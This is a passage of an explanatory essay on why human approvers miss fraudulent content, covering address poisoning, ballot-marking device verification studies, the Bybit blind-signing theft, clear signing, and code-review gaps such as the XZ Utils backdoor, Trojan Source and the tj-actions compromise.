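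Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count of attempts in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*. They searched records from July 2022 to June 2024 on Ethereum and a similar network, Binance Smart Chain, and found 270 million attempts against 17 million addresses. Only 6,633 attempts, about one in 40,000, led to a payment, but the losses came to at least $83.8 million. An attempt cost about a dollar on Ethereum and a cent on Binance Smart Chain. Victims were more likely to pick a lookalike that closely resembled the real address, as one would expect if people checked only part of it.

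*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of currencies on Ethereum alone, up to May 2025. It identifies 4,209 mistaken payments worth about $166 million. About $70 million of that came from a single payment in May 2024. The intended address and the wrong one both began with d9A1 and ended with 853a91.

According to Dau and colleagues, the victim in that case had first sent a small sum to the correct address, possibly as a test. Within minutes the attacker had added the lookalike address to the victim's history, and about an hour later the victim sent the $70 million to the lookalike. A test payment shows that an address works, but it protects the next payment only if the sender uses the same address again.

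Attacks have continued since then. *CyLab researchers uncover 270 million crypto phishing attempts* reports that a Carnegie Mellon University tool detected a successful $50 million attack on 19 December 2025. *Address Poisoning*, by the security company Blockaid, reports 65.4 million poisoning transactions since January 2025 and notes that an Ethereum upgrade in December 2025 cut transaction fees about sixfold, making attempts cheaper.

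Blockaid also says about one attempt in 200 succeeds, which is 200 times the rate in Tsuchiya and colleagues' data. The two counts probably define attempts and successes differently, since fraud is unlikely to have become that much more effective in so short a time. Blockaid also sells protection against such attacks. The academic figures are a better guide because Tsuchiya and colleagues and Dau and colleagues explain how they decided what to count.

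These victims could compare the address with their own transaction history, but the attacker could write to that history. Even comparing all 40 characters with the poisoned entry would have shown a perfect match. The comparison helps only if the correct address comes from somewhere the attacker cannot alter, such as a contact list the user filled in earlier.

### Ballots that don't match the vote

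Voters face a similar task when a machine fills in their ballot. A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen computer that prints the voter's choices on paper. The voter can read the paper before feeding it into a scanner, which counts the votes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's guide *No Simple Answers* (2022) describes how Georgia adopted these machines for every in-person voter shortly before the 2020 election.

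Paper ballots let officials recount an election by hand, which protects against a faulty or hacked scanner. They offer less protection if the marking device prints the wrong name, because every recount will repeat the error and only the voter knows which name should be there.

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether voters would notice errors on their printed ballots. In 2019 they set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using real voting machines they had bought on eBay and reprogrammed. They told 241 participants that the study was about how easy a new machine was to use. The ballot had 13 contests from the city's 2018 election. The touchscreen showed everything correctly, but each printed ballot had an error in one contest.

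Ninety-one people voted without any special help. An observer saw 40% of them look at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Bernhard and colleagues then tried six ways to raise these rates, each with a separate group.

| What participants received | People | Looked at the printout | Reported the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 91 | 39.7% | 6.6% |
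| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| An instruction at check-in to check the ballot | 30 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| A reminder after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| A question after printing about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 38.7% | 12.9% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the reminder | 13 | 100.0% | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question | 21 | 95.2% | 85.7% |

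The sign had no effect, and 11 of the 30 people who walked past it did not notice it. Speaking to people before they voted did no better. A reminder after printing got nearly everyone to look at the ballot, but five out of six still did not report the error.

Some participants' comments help explain why. One answered the poll worker's question with "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." Five who noticed a discrepancy thought they might have made the mistake themselves, and one of them could not remember whether they had voted in that contest. Without a record of their choices, they could not tell whether they or the machine had made the error.

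The largest improvement came from giving people a written list of candidates to vote for. Bernhard and colleagues assigned every participant in these two groups the same random mix of candidates from different parties, and participants could take the list to the scanner. Of the 26 who followed the list exactly, 73% noticed the error, compared with one of the eight who deviated from it.

These groups were small, and only the list and question together raised reporting by a statistically significant amount. The list was also artificial, and people instructed to vote for unfamiliar candidates may check their ballots more carefully than people voting as they please. Bernhard and colleagues tentatively recommend that voters bring their own lists, but they did not test this.

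Some voters could check their ballots from memory because they had voted for one party throughout. Of these 105 participants, 15 detected the error. In nine of those 15 cases, the machine had switched a vote to another party, and six of the nine participants wrote that they noticed the error because they saw the wrong party.

### How many complaints an altered election would produce

A voter who catches an error can correct their own ballot, but protecting the election requires enough complaints for officials to act. Bernhard and colleagues calculated how many voters would complain.

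Suppose *n* people vote and the apparent winner's margin is a fraction *m* of the votes. Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so the attacker needs *nm*/2 altered ballots to survive. If voters catch and correct a fraction *d* of the errors, the attacker has to alter *nm*/(2(1 − *d*)) ballots to end up with that many. The fraction of all voters who complain is then

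*a* = *md* / (2(1 − *d*)).

With a margin of 0.5% and the study's 6.6% detection rate, about 0.018% of voters would complain, or fewer than one in 5,000. Officials could easily attribute those complaints to voter confusion. At the best group's detection rate of 86%, about one voter in 67 would complain. For complaints to reach 1% of voters, a threshold at which officials might consider something as drastic as a new election, voters would need to catch more than 80% of errors.

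The result depends heavily on how many people use the machines. In Maryland, most people mark ballots by hand and 1.8% use a marking device, so an attacker would have to alter a much larger share of the machine-printed ballots. A detection rate of 6.7% would then be enough for 1% of device users to complain. The model assumes that the attacker picks voters at random, but a hacked machine could target those who seem less likely to check, such as people who leave some contests blank or use large text.

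Experts disagree about how to respond to voters not checking their printed ballots. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, object that these machines put hackable software between the voter and the paper, which marking a ballot by hand does not. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, thinks that election officials can gain confidence in the machines through suitable auditing, and so keep their advantages for voters who have difficulty marking paper. The disagreement is largely about whether officials can test the machines well enough to make up for voters who don't check. Bernhard and colleagues doubt that they can, and recommend hand-marked ballots until there is evidence that voters verify printed ones in real elections.

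A mock election has nothing at stake, so participants may have been less careful than real voters. They were also unusually well educated. But Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks found similar habits at a real polling place. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* reports that half the voters there did not inspect their ballots, and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds on a ballot with 18 contests.

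### Text for the voter and a barcode for the scanner

Some ballot-marking devices print each vote twice, once as text and once in a barcode. Voters read the text, but the news site WhoWhatWhy points out that the scanner counts the barcode, which voters have no way to verify. Even a voter with a perfect list and plenty of time could confirm every name and still cast a vote for somebody else if the barcode doesn't match the text.

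Officials can catch such a mismatch by reading the text on a sample of ballots and comparing it with the machine count. This works only if voters have checked the text, since a machine that puts the same wrong name in both the text and the code will pass. A more direct remedy is to have the scanner count the marks or words that voters can read. Colorado announced in 2019 that it would stop using ballots with QR codes, and Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to stop counting votes from QR codes by July 2026.

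An agent's summary of a payment can create the same split between what the approver reads and what the bank receives.

### An independent reference and a required comparison

People might miss errors because they cannot see them or because they don't look. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) set out to separate these explanations in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* and concluded that most voters can verify a printed ballot, but most don't. Kortum et al. (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, found strong evidence that voters can. They altered ballots and required participants to check them against the list they had voted from, and the participants made four errors across 1,440 contests. Neither the length of the ballot nor the position of the altered contest made any difference.

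So people's eyesight and patience are good enough for this job under the right conditions. Participants in the 2022 experiment had a correct version to compare with the content, and they had to compare them. Bernhard's voters who received only a reminder looked at the ballot without a list, and most missed the error. WhatsApp users can get the correct code from the other person, but most never do.

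Even with both conditions in place, people can miss a difference if the material is hard to compare. Turner's participants had the two codes side by side and were told to compare them, but they still accepted more than 40% of the near matches when the codes were 60 digits long. Five-digit groups look much alike and are harder to compare than candidates' names, which mean something to voters.

In the Harlow Paper case, the independent reference was the company's ledger. An approval screen could require the approver to enter the account number from the ledger before the payment goes ahead. This would force a comparison, which a button marked "I have checked the details" does not. If the ledger is digital, software can compare the two numbers and leave the approver to investigate any difference.

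## The Bybit theft of 2025 and blind signing

On 21 February 2025, staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. The transaction they signed instead gave thieves control of one of the wallets, and the thieves emptied it within minutes. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* puts the loss at about $1.46 billion, more than in any earlier cryptocurrency theft. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government.

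Bybit's signers saw the transfer they meant to make on a website, but the transaction they actually signed went to a small hardware device with its own display.

### How the wallet worked

The money was in a cold wallet. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that cold wallets stay disconnected from the internet. Bybit was topping up another wallet that was easier to pay from. The cold wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain and can hold funds. It was also a multi-signature wallet, meaning that it acted only when enough of its listed owners, in this case three, had signed the same transaction.

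*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how Bybit collected signatures for a transaction using software from a company called Safe. One signer proposes a transaction on Safe's website and signs it. Safe's server stores the proposal, and the website shows it to the other signers. Each signer has a hardware device that holds their private key and never passes it to the computer. The website sends the transaction to the device, the device shows some form of it on a small screen, and the owner presses a button to sign. Once three valid signatures exist, anyone can submit the transaction to Ethereum, and in the Bybit theft the attacker submitted it.

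What each device signs is a hash, computed as

*h* = H(0x1901 ‖ *D* ‖ *M*),

where H is a 256-bit hash function, ‖ joins strings together and 0x1901 is a fixed two-byte prefix. *D* is a hash of data that identifies the wallet, so a signature for one wallet is useless on another. *M* is a hash of the transaction's fields, which include the recipient, the amount, any instructions for the recipient (called "data"), the type of operation, and a counter that goes up with every transaction. Because of the counter, nobody can run the same approval twice, as happened with the repeated Harlow Paper payment.

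Before running a transaction, the wallet computes *h* again from the transaction's fields and checks the signatures against the result. This check worked correctly at Bybit, where the wallet ran exactly the transaction that three people had signed.

### What the signers saw and what they signed

According to a forensic report by the security company Sygnia, quoted in DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*, malicious code from Safe's infrastructure caused the theft, and investigators had found no intrusion at Bybit itself.

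| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Website | A routine transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, to the correct address |
| Hardware device | Technical fields of a different transaction |
| Signatures | The hash of that different transaction |
| Effect on the blockchain | Replacement of the code that controlled the wallet |

The first row is based mainly on what Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last person to sign, said in a livestream two hours after the theft. According to CertiK, Zhou said that all the signers saw the correct address and transaction data on the website, and that the web address was really Safe's. Bybit later said in a statement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025), that the attack had "masked the signing interface".

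Zhou also said that he had not verified the transaction data on his Ledger hardware device before signing. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* says only that he admitted to not fully verifying the transaction. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that helped trace the stolen funds, told Communications of the ACM that the signers in general had approved without checking the full details on the device.

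It is less certain what the signers would have seen on the Ledger's screen. Safeheron, a wallet security company, writes that the Ledger displayed only the parameters of a contract interaction. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the request on two other products, the MetaMask browser wallet and the Trezor Model T device. Both could list the request's fields, but much of the content was hexadecimal code, and the intended and malicious versions looked similar enough to be confused.

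A signer who knew what to look for would have had some clues. The amount of ether was zero, although Bybit was supposed to be sending ether. The recipient was a contract that the attackers had deployed three days earlier. The operation field was 1, which means a "delegate call", instead of 0, which means an ordinary call. In an ordinary call, the wallet sends money or a request to another contract, which runs its own code on its own records. In a delegate call, the wallet runs the other contract's code as if it were its own, so that code can rewrite the wallet's records.

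None of these clues was conclusive. The data field specified a call to a function named "transfer", and a transfer of tokens (assets other than ether) normally shows zero ether because the amount is in the data. Rivas and colleagues also found that Bybit had made a similar delegate call on 14 January to move tokens. A signer who remembered that transaction might have thought the 1 was normal.

A Safe wallet consists of a small contract that holds the funds and a second contract that sets the rules for spending them. The first contract stores the second's address. The function named "transfer" in the malicious transaction overwrote that address and moved no funds. The wallet now followed rules written by the attackers, which required no signatures from Bybit. In further transactions, which no signer approved, the attackers took 401,347 ether and more than 110,000 units of three tokens linked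 to ether. Safeheron puts the start of the supposed transfer at 22:13 Singapore time, and CertiK's timeline shows the wallet being emptied at 22:16.

### Why three signatures protected no better than one

Requiring three signatures protects against a thief who steals one or two keys and against a single dishonest employee. It can also protect against mistakes if the signers check separately. If each of *k* signers has a chance *p* of noticing a fraudulent transaction, independently of the others, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 20%, three signers together catch nearly half of frauds.

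For people who looked only at the website, *p* was zero, because the page displayed nothing wrong. The formula then gives zero for any number of signers. Bybit could have required ten signatures and obtained ten approvals of the same false picture. What would have helped is a second source of information, even for just one of the three signers, as long as that person could stop the transfer. (In a wallet with more owners than it needs signatures, one refusal isn't enough, because someone else can sign instead. The person who refuses also has to tell the others why.)

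A program could also have caught the mismatch. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server stored the intended transfer next to a signature for the malicious one. If so, the later signers opened a proposal whose signature did not match the transaction on their screens, and nothing checked it. Safe's server now rejects such proposals, which makes the fraud harder to hide. But attackers who control a web page could still store the malicious transaction and make the page display something else.

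### Recomputing the hash on another machine

The signers could have detected the fraud without understanding the attackers' data. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends a three-step check that includes running a verification script on a separate, secure computer and comparing its result with the one on the hardware device.

1. The signer establishes what the transaction should be from sources other than the signing website. The recipient can come from the company's own records, the amount from the payment instruction, and the counter from the blockchain.
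2. On a separate computer, software from another author computes the hash of those fields.
3. The signer compares this hash with the one on the hardware device and signs only if they are identical. (Some devices show *D* and *M* instead of *h*, and the signer can compare those.)

At Bybit, the separate computer would have produced the hash of an ether transfer, while the device would have shown the hash of a delegate call to an unknown contract. Two unrelated hashes of 64 hexadecimal characters match in only about four positions on average, so signers could easily have seen the difference. Trail of Bits tells signers to compare every byte, which also guards against a hash that differs in only a few characters.

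The hash contains no more information here than it did in "Approve request *h*?". It is useful because the signer has read the content it was computed from and the attackers could not influence the machine that computed it. If the signers had copied the expected hash from Safe's website, the altered page could have shown them the hash of the malicious transaction, which would have matched the hash on the device. A poisoned transaction history misleads people in the same way.

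A verification script is only partly independent if it downloads the pending transaction from Safe's server to save the signer some typing. If Rivas and colleagues are right about what the server held, the script would have downloaded the intended transfer and revealed the mismatch. But if the server had held the malicious transaction, the script's result would have matched the device's, and the signer could have caught the problem only by reading the downloaded fields.

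### Whether signers can do this at work

Few people carry out such checks. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) estimates that a rigorous cross-check takes several minutes per transaction and calls it unrealistic to expect this of ordinary users. It adds that even a side-by-side view of the two Bybit transactions would have misled people without deep technical knowledge. Taylor Monahan, a security researcher quoted by Blockworks, considered the theft entirely predictable because the industry had relied on blind signing for so long.

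The objection is convincing for someone who makes several small trades a day, but much weaker for a company moving money out of a wallet that holds over a billion dollars. Such transfers are rare and large enough to justify a few minutes from each of three employees. The company also knows in advance whom it wants to pay and how much, so its signers only need to check that the transaction matches those details.

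Signers must decode the data when a transaction is unfamiliar, for example when a company upgrades its wallet or uses a new trading service, because they have no simple expectation to compare with what the device shows. Even in routine cases, tired people may not follow a written procedure, like the voters who ignored the sign above the scanner.

Companies can instead give signers less to check. Bybit normally needed its cold wallet only to send ether and tokens, but the wallet could run any code that three people signed for. Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler contract that can only make those transfers. Signers could read its requests on a device, and attackers would have no delegate calls to abuse. They also suggest an internal service that tests each transaction against fixed policies. Trail of Bits suggests turning off delegate calls, restricting where funds can go, and delaying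 large transfers to give people time to react.

Any of the first three measures would probably have stopped this theft, whatever the signers believed. Many companies later claimed that their products would have prevented it. Blockworks was sceptical of most of them but accepted the case for strict signing policies. But a policy service is another system that attackers can target. Monahan warned that elaborate wallet products "make your attack surface LARGER, not smaller".

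A fixed rule also differs from software that looks for suspicious patterns. Bybit already had such software, an "AI Risk Engine" that inspected withdrawals. Communications of the ACM reports that the engine probably did not monitor changes to web pages. Oded Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, explained that transactions obtained by deceiving people can look normal to such systems. A rule that the cold wallet may transfer funds only to listed addresses applies whether or not a request looks normal.

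### EIP-712 and its limits

Ethereum's developers had been trying to end blind signing for years before the theft. EIP-712, the standard behind the hash formula above, was an early attempt. It requires an application to send the wallet named fields and a schema that gives each field's type. The wallet can then display fields such as the recipient and the amount, and compute the hash from the same fields. Before this, people often had to sign a bare hash or a long string of hexadecimal digits.

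The attack succeeded even though Safe used EIP-712. One of the fields was an encoded instruction to another contract, and EIP-712 provides no way to decode it. A device could label the field "data" and display it accurately, and the signer would still not know what it meant. Rivas and colleagues concluded that the standard is insufficient for nested operations of this kind.

Even without nesting, a field can be accurate but hard to use. Trail of Bits gives the example of a currency exchange where the amount going in is 500000000000000000 and the minimum coming out is 800000000. These mean 0.5 ether and 800 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. The first number has 18 decimal places and the second has six, but the numbers don't show this. The deadline, 1715157000, is a count of seconds that means 8:30 a.m. on 8 May 2024.

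Signers using EIP-712 must therefore trust that the device shows the same fields it signs, and they must know how to interpret those fields. Signers whose devices don't support EIP-712 still have to rely on blind signing.

### Clear signing

Under ERC-7730, which Ledger first proposed and Trail of Bits calls EIP-7730, a contract's developer writes a file that specifies how wallets should present each of the contract's functions: which words to use, which numbers are token amounts, and which are dates. With this file, the device can turn the figures above into "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC", followed by the time limit. The industry calls this clear signing.

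Developers previously had to build a separate app for each brand of device, and in June 2025 Ledger's devices had fewer than 200 apps. Writing a description file takes a few hours. On 12 May 2026 a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum, launched clear signing as an open standard. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), the announcement on the Foundation's blog, lists the Bybit theft among the losses that blind signing contributed to.

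Signers who use clear signing have to trust whoever wrote and checked the description. A description file could label a grant of control as a routine update, and the device would display that label. In 2025 Ledger's own security team reviewed each file for misleading or missing information. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits* explains that under the 2026 arrangement anyone can submit a description, independent reviewers attest to its accuracy under a companion standard, ERC-8176, and each wallet decides whose attestations to accept. The Ethereum Foundation maintains the registry. Users therefore rely on the wallet maker's choice of reviewers, which few of them will ever examine.

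The device's software also has to be sound. Trail of Bits wrote in 2025 that users could be more confident that their hardware wallet displays exactly what they are signing, since malware on a computer cannot reach the device without exploiting a flaw in it. A year later, researchers found such a flaw. Faridi (2026), in *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw*, reports that in some of Ledger's clear-signing screens, a malicious application could interfere with the data awaiting signature while the user was still reading the description. Clear signing is reliable only if the displayed text and the data to be signed stay the same until the user approves, and with this flaw they might not have.

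Clear signing might not have prevented the Bybit theft. ERC-7730 ties each description to a particular contract's address, so the attackers' contract, which also had a function called "transfer", would not have qualified for a genuine token's description. But nobody would have reviewed a description for a contract only three days old. At best, the device could have described the outer request as a delegate call and marked the inner instruction as unknown. That would have been a good reason to stop if the signers rarely saw unknown instructions, but they would probably have carried on if half their ordinary transactions also contained them.

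### Transaction simulation

A simulator runs a proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state and reports what would change. It shows the transaction's effects and not just its instructions, so it doesn't need a written description. CertiK recommends simulation as a safeguard against blind signing.

CertiK also describes a case in which simulation failed. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service, after compromising several developers' computers. Safe's interface displayed legitimate transactions while the hardware devices received malicious ones, much as at Bybit four months later. The developers reviewed the interface by eye and ran simulations, but neither check revealed a problem. The simulations probably missed the attack because the developers simulated the transaction shown on the screen. A simulator is useful only if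 it receives the exact data that the device will sign and reports the result through a display that the attacker does not control.

The report also has to include the right effects. The transaction that Bybit's signers approved moved no money out of the wallet, which is the effect many people would look for in a simulation. A simulator that listed only changes in balances would have shown nothing. One that listed changes to the wallet's stored records would have shown a new address for the controlling code, but a signer would still have had to recognise that as dangerous. The state of the blockchain can also change between the simulation and the transaction running, so the result may differ from even a truthful simulation.

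WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost $230 million in a 2024 attack that Trail of Bits groups with those on Radiant and Bybit. The WazirX and Radiant thefts were public months before Bybit's signers approved their transfer.

### Thefts in 2026

In April 2026 thieves took control of Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. A council of five people governed it, and any two of them could authorise a change. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, found that the thieves had used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign malicious transactions in advance. BlockSec worked from public blockchain data before Drift had published a full account, so it is not clear what the two members saw on their screens. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in its analysis, *Drift Protocol Exploit*, that they unwittingly signed a transfer of administrative control.

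These approvals were more dangerous because they did not expire. A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after signing, but an optional feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid indefinitely. The attacker held the signed transactions until a convenient moment and then ran them in quick succession.

OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) discussed this danger the day after the Bybit theft. It considered whether people who cannot see what they are signing could still sign safely, and proposed a method that relies on signatures expiring. Each signer first makes sure that no durable nonce is available for their account, because the method doesn't work with durable nonces, which allow a signature to be used at any time. One person then signs, everyone waits two minutes for any hidden signatures to expire, and they check the blockchain for unexpected transactions before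 the next person signs. A malicious transaction that needs two signatures can't run with only the first, which has expired by the time the second person signs.

The largest theft of 2026 involved no human signers. On 29 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, more than four times the Bybit loss. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, explains that nobody stole the exchange's keys. Exchanges let software authorise withdrawals from their connected wallets without a person approving each one, so that customers are paid quickly, and Binance's systems signed every transaction that the attacker wrote. Donnelly adds that another exchange, Bitget, had lost $387 million the same way in September. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) suggested that the attacker may have hijacked the system that triggers the release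 of money from the vault. Both accounts appeared the day after the Binance theft, so later investigation may correct them.

Most of the Binance transactions were ordinary payments. But one signature, like those at Bybit, handed over control of a wallet. This wallet held more than $2.5 billion, and the attacker emptied it without needing Binance to sign anything else. Automating the approval had removed the misleading screen and the distracted signer, but the software had no independent way to check whether Binance wanted the transaction.

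## Reviewing code through diffs and descriptions

Bybit's signers would have needed specialist knowledge to read the transaction on their devices. Programmers who approve each other's code can usually read all of it, because it is written in a language they know. Most teams use pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a shared project. A pull request has a title, a description and a diff. A reviewer reads it, comments and approves it, and someone then merges the changes. AI agents now open many pull requests and write the descriptions as well as the code.

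### What a reviewer approves

Git, the version-control program that most projects use, stores a project as a series of commits. Each commit records the state of every file, along with a message, an author and the hash of the commit before it. Git hashes each file, then each folder's list of names and hashes, and finally the commit record, which contains the hash of the top folder. Changing one character in any file, or anywhere in the project's earlier history, therefore changes the commit hash. (Most projects still use SHA-1 here, in a version that detects the known collision attacks.)

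Reviewers read a diff rather than the whole snapshot. Software computes the diff by comparing the proposed version with the version it branched off from. The diff contains the changed lines and usually three unchanged lines on either side. GitHub, the largest host for such projects, hides very long diffs and files it recognises as machine-generated until the reviewer clicks on them. For most binary (non-text) files, it shows only that the file has changed.

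A diff can also leave out the code that matters, because it shows only what changed. Suppose the company that pays Harlow Paper has an agent improve its payment program. The diff replaces `pay(invoice)` with `check_and_pay(invoice)`, which looks safer. But `check_and_pay` is an old function in another file, and it skips the check for regular suppliers. The reviewer will miss this unless they already know it or open that file.

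Earlier research collected in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) suggests that reviewers' familiarity with the code matters. Many developers review parts of a project they never worked on, and parts with a larger share of inexpert reviewers tend to have more defects after release. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) tested the effect of familiarity by planting small changes in code and asking people to find them. In an analysis with a sample of 35, participants found 88.5% of the changes in code they had written themselves (taking about 37 seconds per change), 80% in code they had produced with a language model (about 60 seconds), and 66.9% in code they had never seen (about 109 seconds). Someone reviewing an agent's work on an unfamiliar project is likely to perform more like the people who had never seen the code.

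### Approvals that outlive the reviewed code

The proposer of a pull request can push (upload) more commits after a reviewer has approved it. Unless the project takes precautions, the approval still counts, even though the reviewer has never seen the new code. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that buggy code can enter the main version this way, and that an attacker could wait for approval and add dangerous code just before the merge.

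GitHub has a setting that dismisses existing approvals when someone pushes new commits. GitHub's *Improve documentation for "last pusher" branch protection* describes a second setting that requires approval from someone other than the last person to push. Without it, a reviewer could add a commit to a colleague's pull request and then be the only person to approve the result. Project owners have to turn these settings on.

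Until 2023, even GitHub projects that dismissed old approvals had gaps. In *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), GitHub announced that an approval would count only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. Projects that dismiss stale approvals would now also dismiss them when the merge base changes. The merge base is the older version from which GitHub computes the diff, so a different base can produce a different diff even if the proposed commit stays the same. GitHub also began to reject merges prepared by hand if the contents differed from the merge GitHub would have made itself. Combining two versions of a project can require edits, and a person doing it by hand could slip in lines that no reviewer had seen.

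Strict dismissal makes reviewers repeat work, since a routine update from the main version cancels approvals even when the proposed changes are the same. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals* tool compares the old and new diffs and cancels an approval only if they differ. This avoids repeated reviews, but it ties the approval to the diff instead of the snapshot. In the payment example, a colleague could edit `check_and_pay` in the main version after the approval. The agent's diff would stay the same and the approval would stand, though the approved line would now do something else.

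### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. In early 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let an attacker into computers through SSH. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) explains that XZ Utils was an attractive target because a single developer had been managing it with a small community, and because some Linux systems load its code into their SSH server.

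The attackers stored the backdoor in the public repository, in files they presented as test data. Compression programs need damaged and unusual archives for testing, so these files looked normal, and their diffs contained nothing a person could read. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) points out that the same code would have been obvious in the program's ordinary source files.

The hidden code still needed a script to insert it into the finished program, and that script was not in the repository. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) describes how Tan put the script on the list of files that Git ignores and included it only in release archives uploaded by hand. Linux distributions then built their packages from such archives. Someone could have read every diff in the repository without seeing the script that activated the backdoor.

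Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but also harmless differences. *Wolves in the Repository* notes that release packages normally differ from the Git version because of the tools that prepare them. The archives also came with signature files, but a signature from Tan could only confirm that Tan had approved the contents.

If distributions had built directly from a reviewed commit, the script would have been missing and the hidden code would have done nothing. *Build Code is Still Code* proposes a further safeguard, running each phase of the build in isolation, and shows that this would have kept the backdoor out of the finished library. Neither measure depends on a reviewer noticing anything suspicious. The software engineer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after he noticed that SSH logins had become slower and investigated why.

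### Trojan Source

With XZ Utils, the code that mattered was outside the diff or unreadable. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson showed that ordinary source code displayed in full can also mislead a reviewer. Unicode, the standard for computer text, includes invisible characters that control writing direction, which are needed for mixing Hebrew or Arabic with English. A review page rearranges the text as these characters direct, but a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, reads the characters in the order they are stored.

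Boucher and Anderson called the resulting attack Trojan Source. A reviewer might see a security check that the compiler treats as a comment and ignores. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) cites their finding that most compilers accept these control characters inside comments and strings, and warns that a command in an approval prompt could mislead an operator in the same way.

The screen here does not make different content look different, much like a payment screen that shows only the last four digits of an account number. This happens even though the diff comes from the right file, through software that the attacker does not control. Checking the commit hash does not help, because the hash correctly covers the bytes that the compiler will read.

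Programs can reliably find invisible characters, so this problem is easier to fix than the one at XZ Utils. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends displaying these characters as visible codes, banning them in high-risk places unless they appear in that form, and raising an alert when the raw text contains control characters that a cleaned-up version does not. GitHub has shown a warning on files with such characters since 2021. The reviewer still has to decide whether the file has a good reason to contain them, as an Arabic translation would.

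### The tj-actions compromise

Many projects on GitHub run automated workflows, for example to test the code in each new pull request. These workflows can use ready-made components called actions. One action, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a pull request changes. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to an alert from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre.

A workflow can specify an action by a commit hash or by a tag, a readable name such as "v35". The action's owner can move a tag to a different commit at any time. In March 2025, attackers used a maintainer's credentials to move tags in this way, according to TAG Security's *tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromise*. The vulnerability record in GCVE (2025) lists every tag from v1 to v45.0.7 as pointing to the same malicious commit on 14 and 15 March.

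Workflows that used a tag ran the malicious code the next time they started. Nothing had changed in the affected projects' own repositories, so there was no pull request to review. The code printed passwords and access keys into the workflow's log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. (TAG Security writes that the code sent them to an external server, but the vulnerability record and ADGM's alert both describe exposure through logs.)

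Workflows that had pinned the action to a commit hash before the attack kept running the old code. By approving the workflow file, their developers had approved one exact version of the action. Developers who used a tag had in effect approved any code that the tag's owner, or someone with the owner's password, might later attach to it.

The hash protected those users only because the commit they had chosen was harmless. Anyone who updated to the malicious commit during the attack, perhaps by accepting an automatic update tool's suggestion, would have locked their workflow to the malicious code. After the owners repaired the tags, workflows that used a tag would have returned to safe code, while a workflow with the malicious hash would have kept requesting the malicious version.

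The diff for such an update replaces one string of 40 hexadecimal characters with another, so the reviewer learns about as much from it as from "Approve request *h*?". To learn what the new version does, the reviewer has to open the action's repository and read the changes. The action may also call other actions by their tags, and a hash for the outer action does not pin those to a version. Attackers had compromised another component, from the reviewdog project, a few days earlier. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, told organisations to check whether they had used it during a window of less than two hours on 11 March.

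### The position of a file and the size of the review

Reviewers can also miss errors that the diff shows plainly. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied whether this depends on the order of the files, which GitHub and similar sites sort alphabetically. They asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change of five short files without telling them that two of the files contained bugs. About half the participants saw one bug in the first file and the other in the last, while the rest saw the two bugs in the reverse order.

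In one bug, a shop's program failed to give some customers a discount that its documentation promised. When the file containing the bug came first, 34 of 56 participants found the bug (61%). When the file came last, 18 of 50 did (36%). Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds, because the ratio of participants who found the bug to those who didn't fell from 34/22 (1.55) to 18/32 (0.56). The chance of finding the bug fell less, by about 40%.

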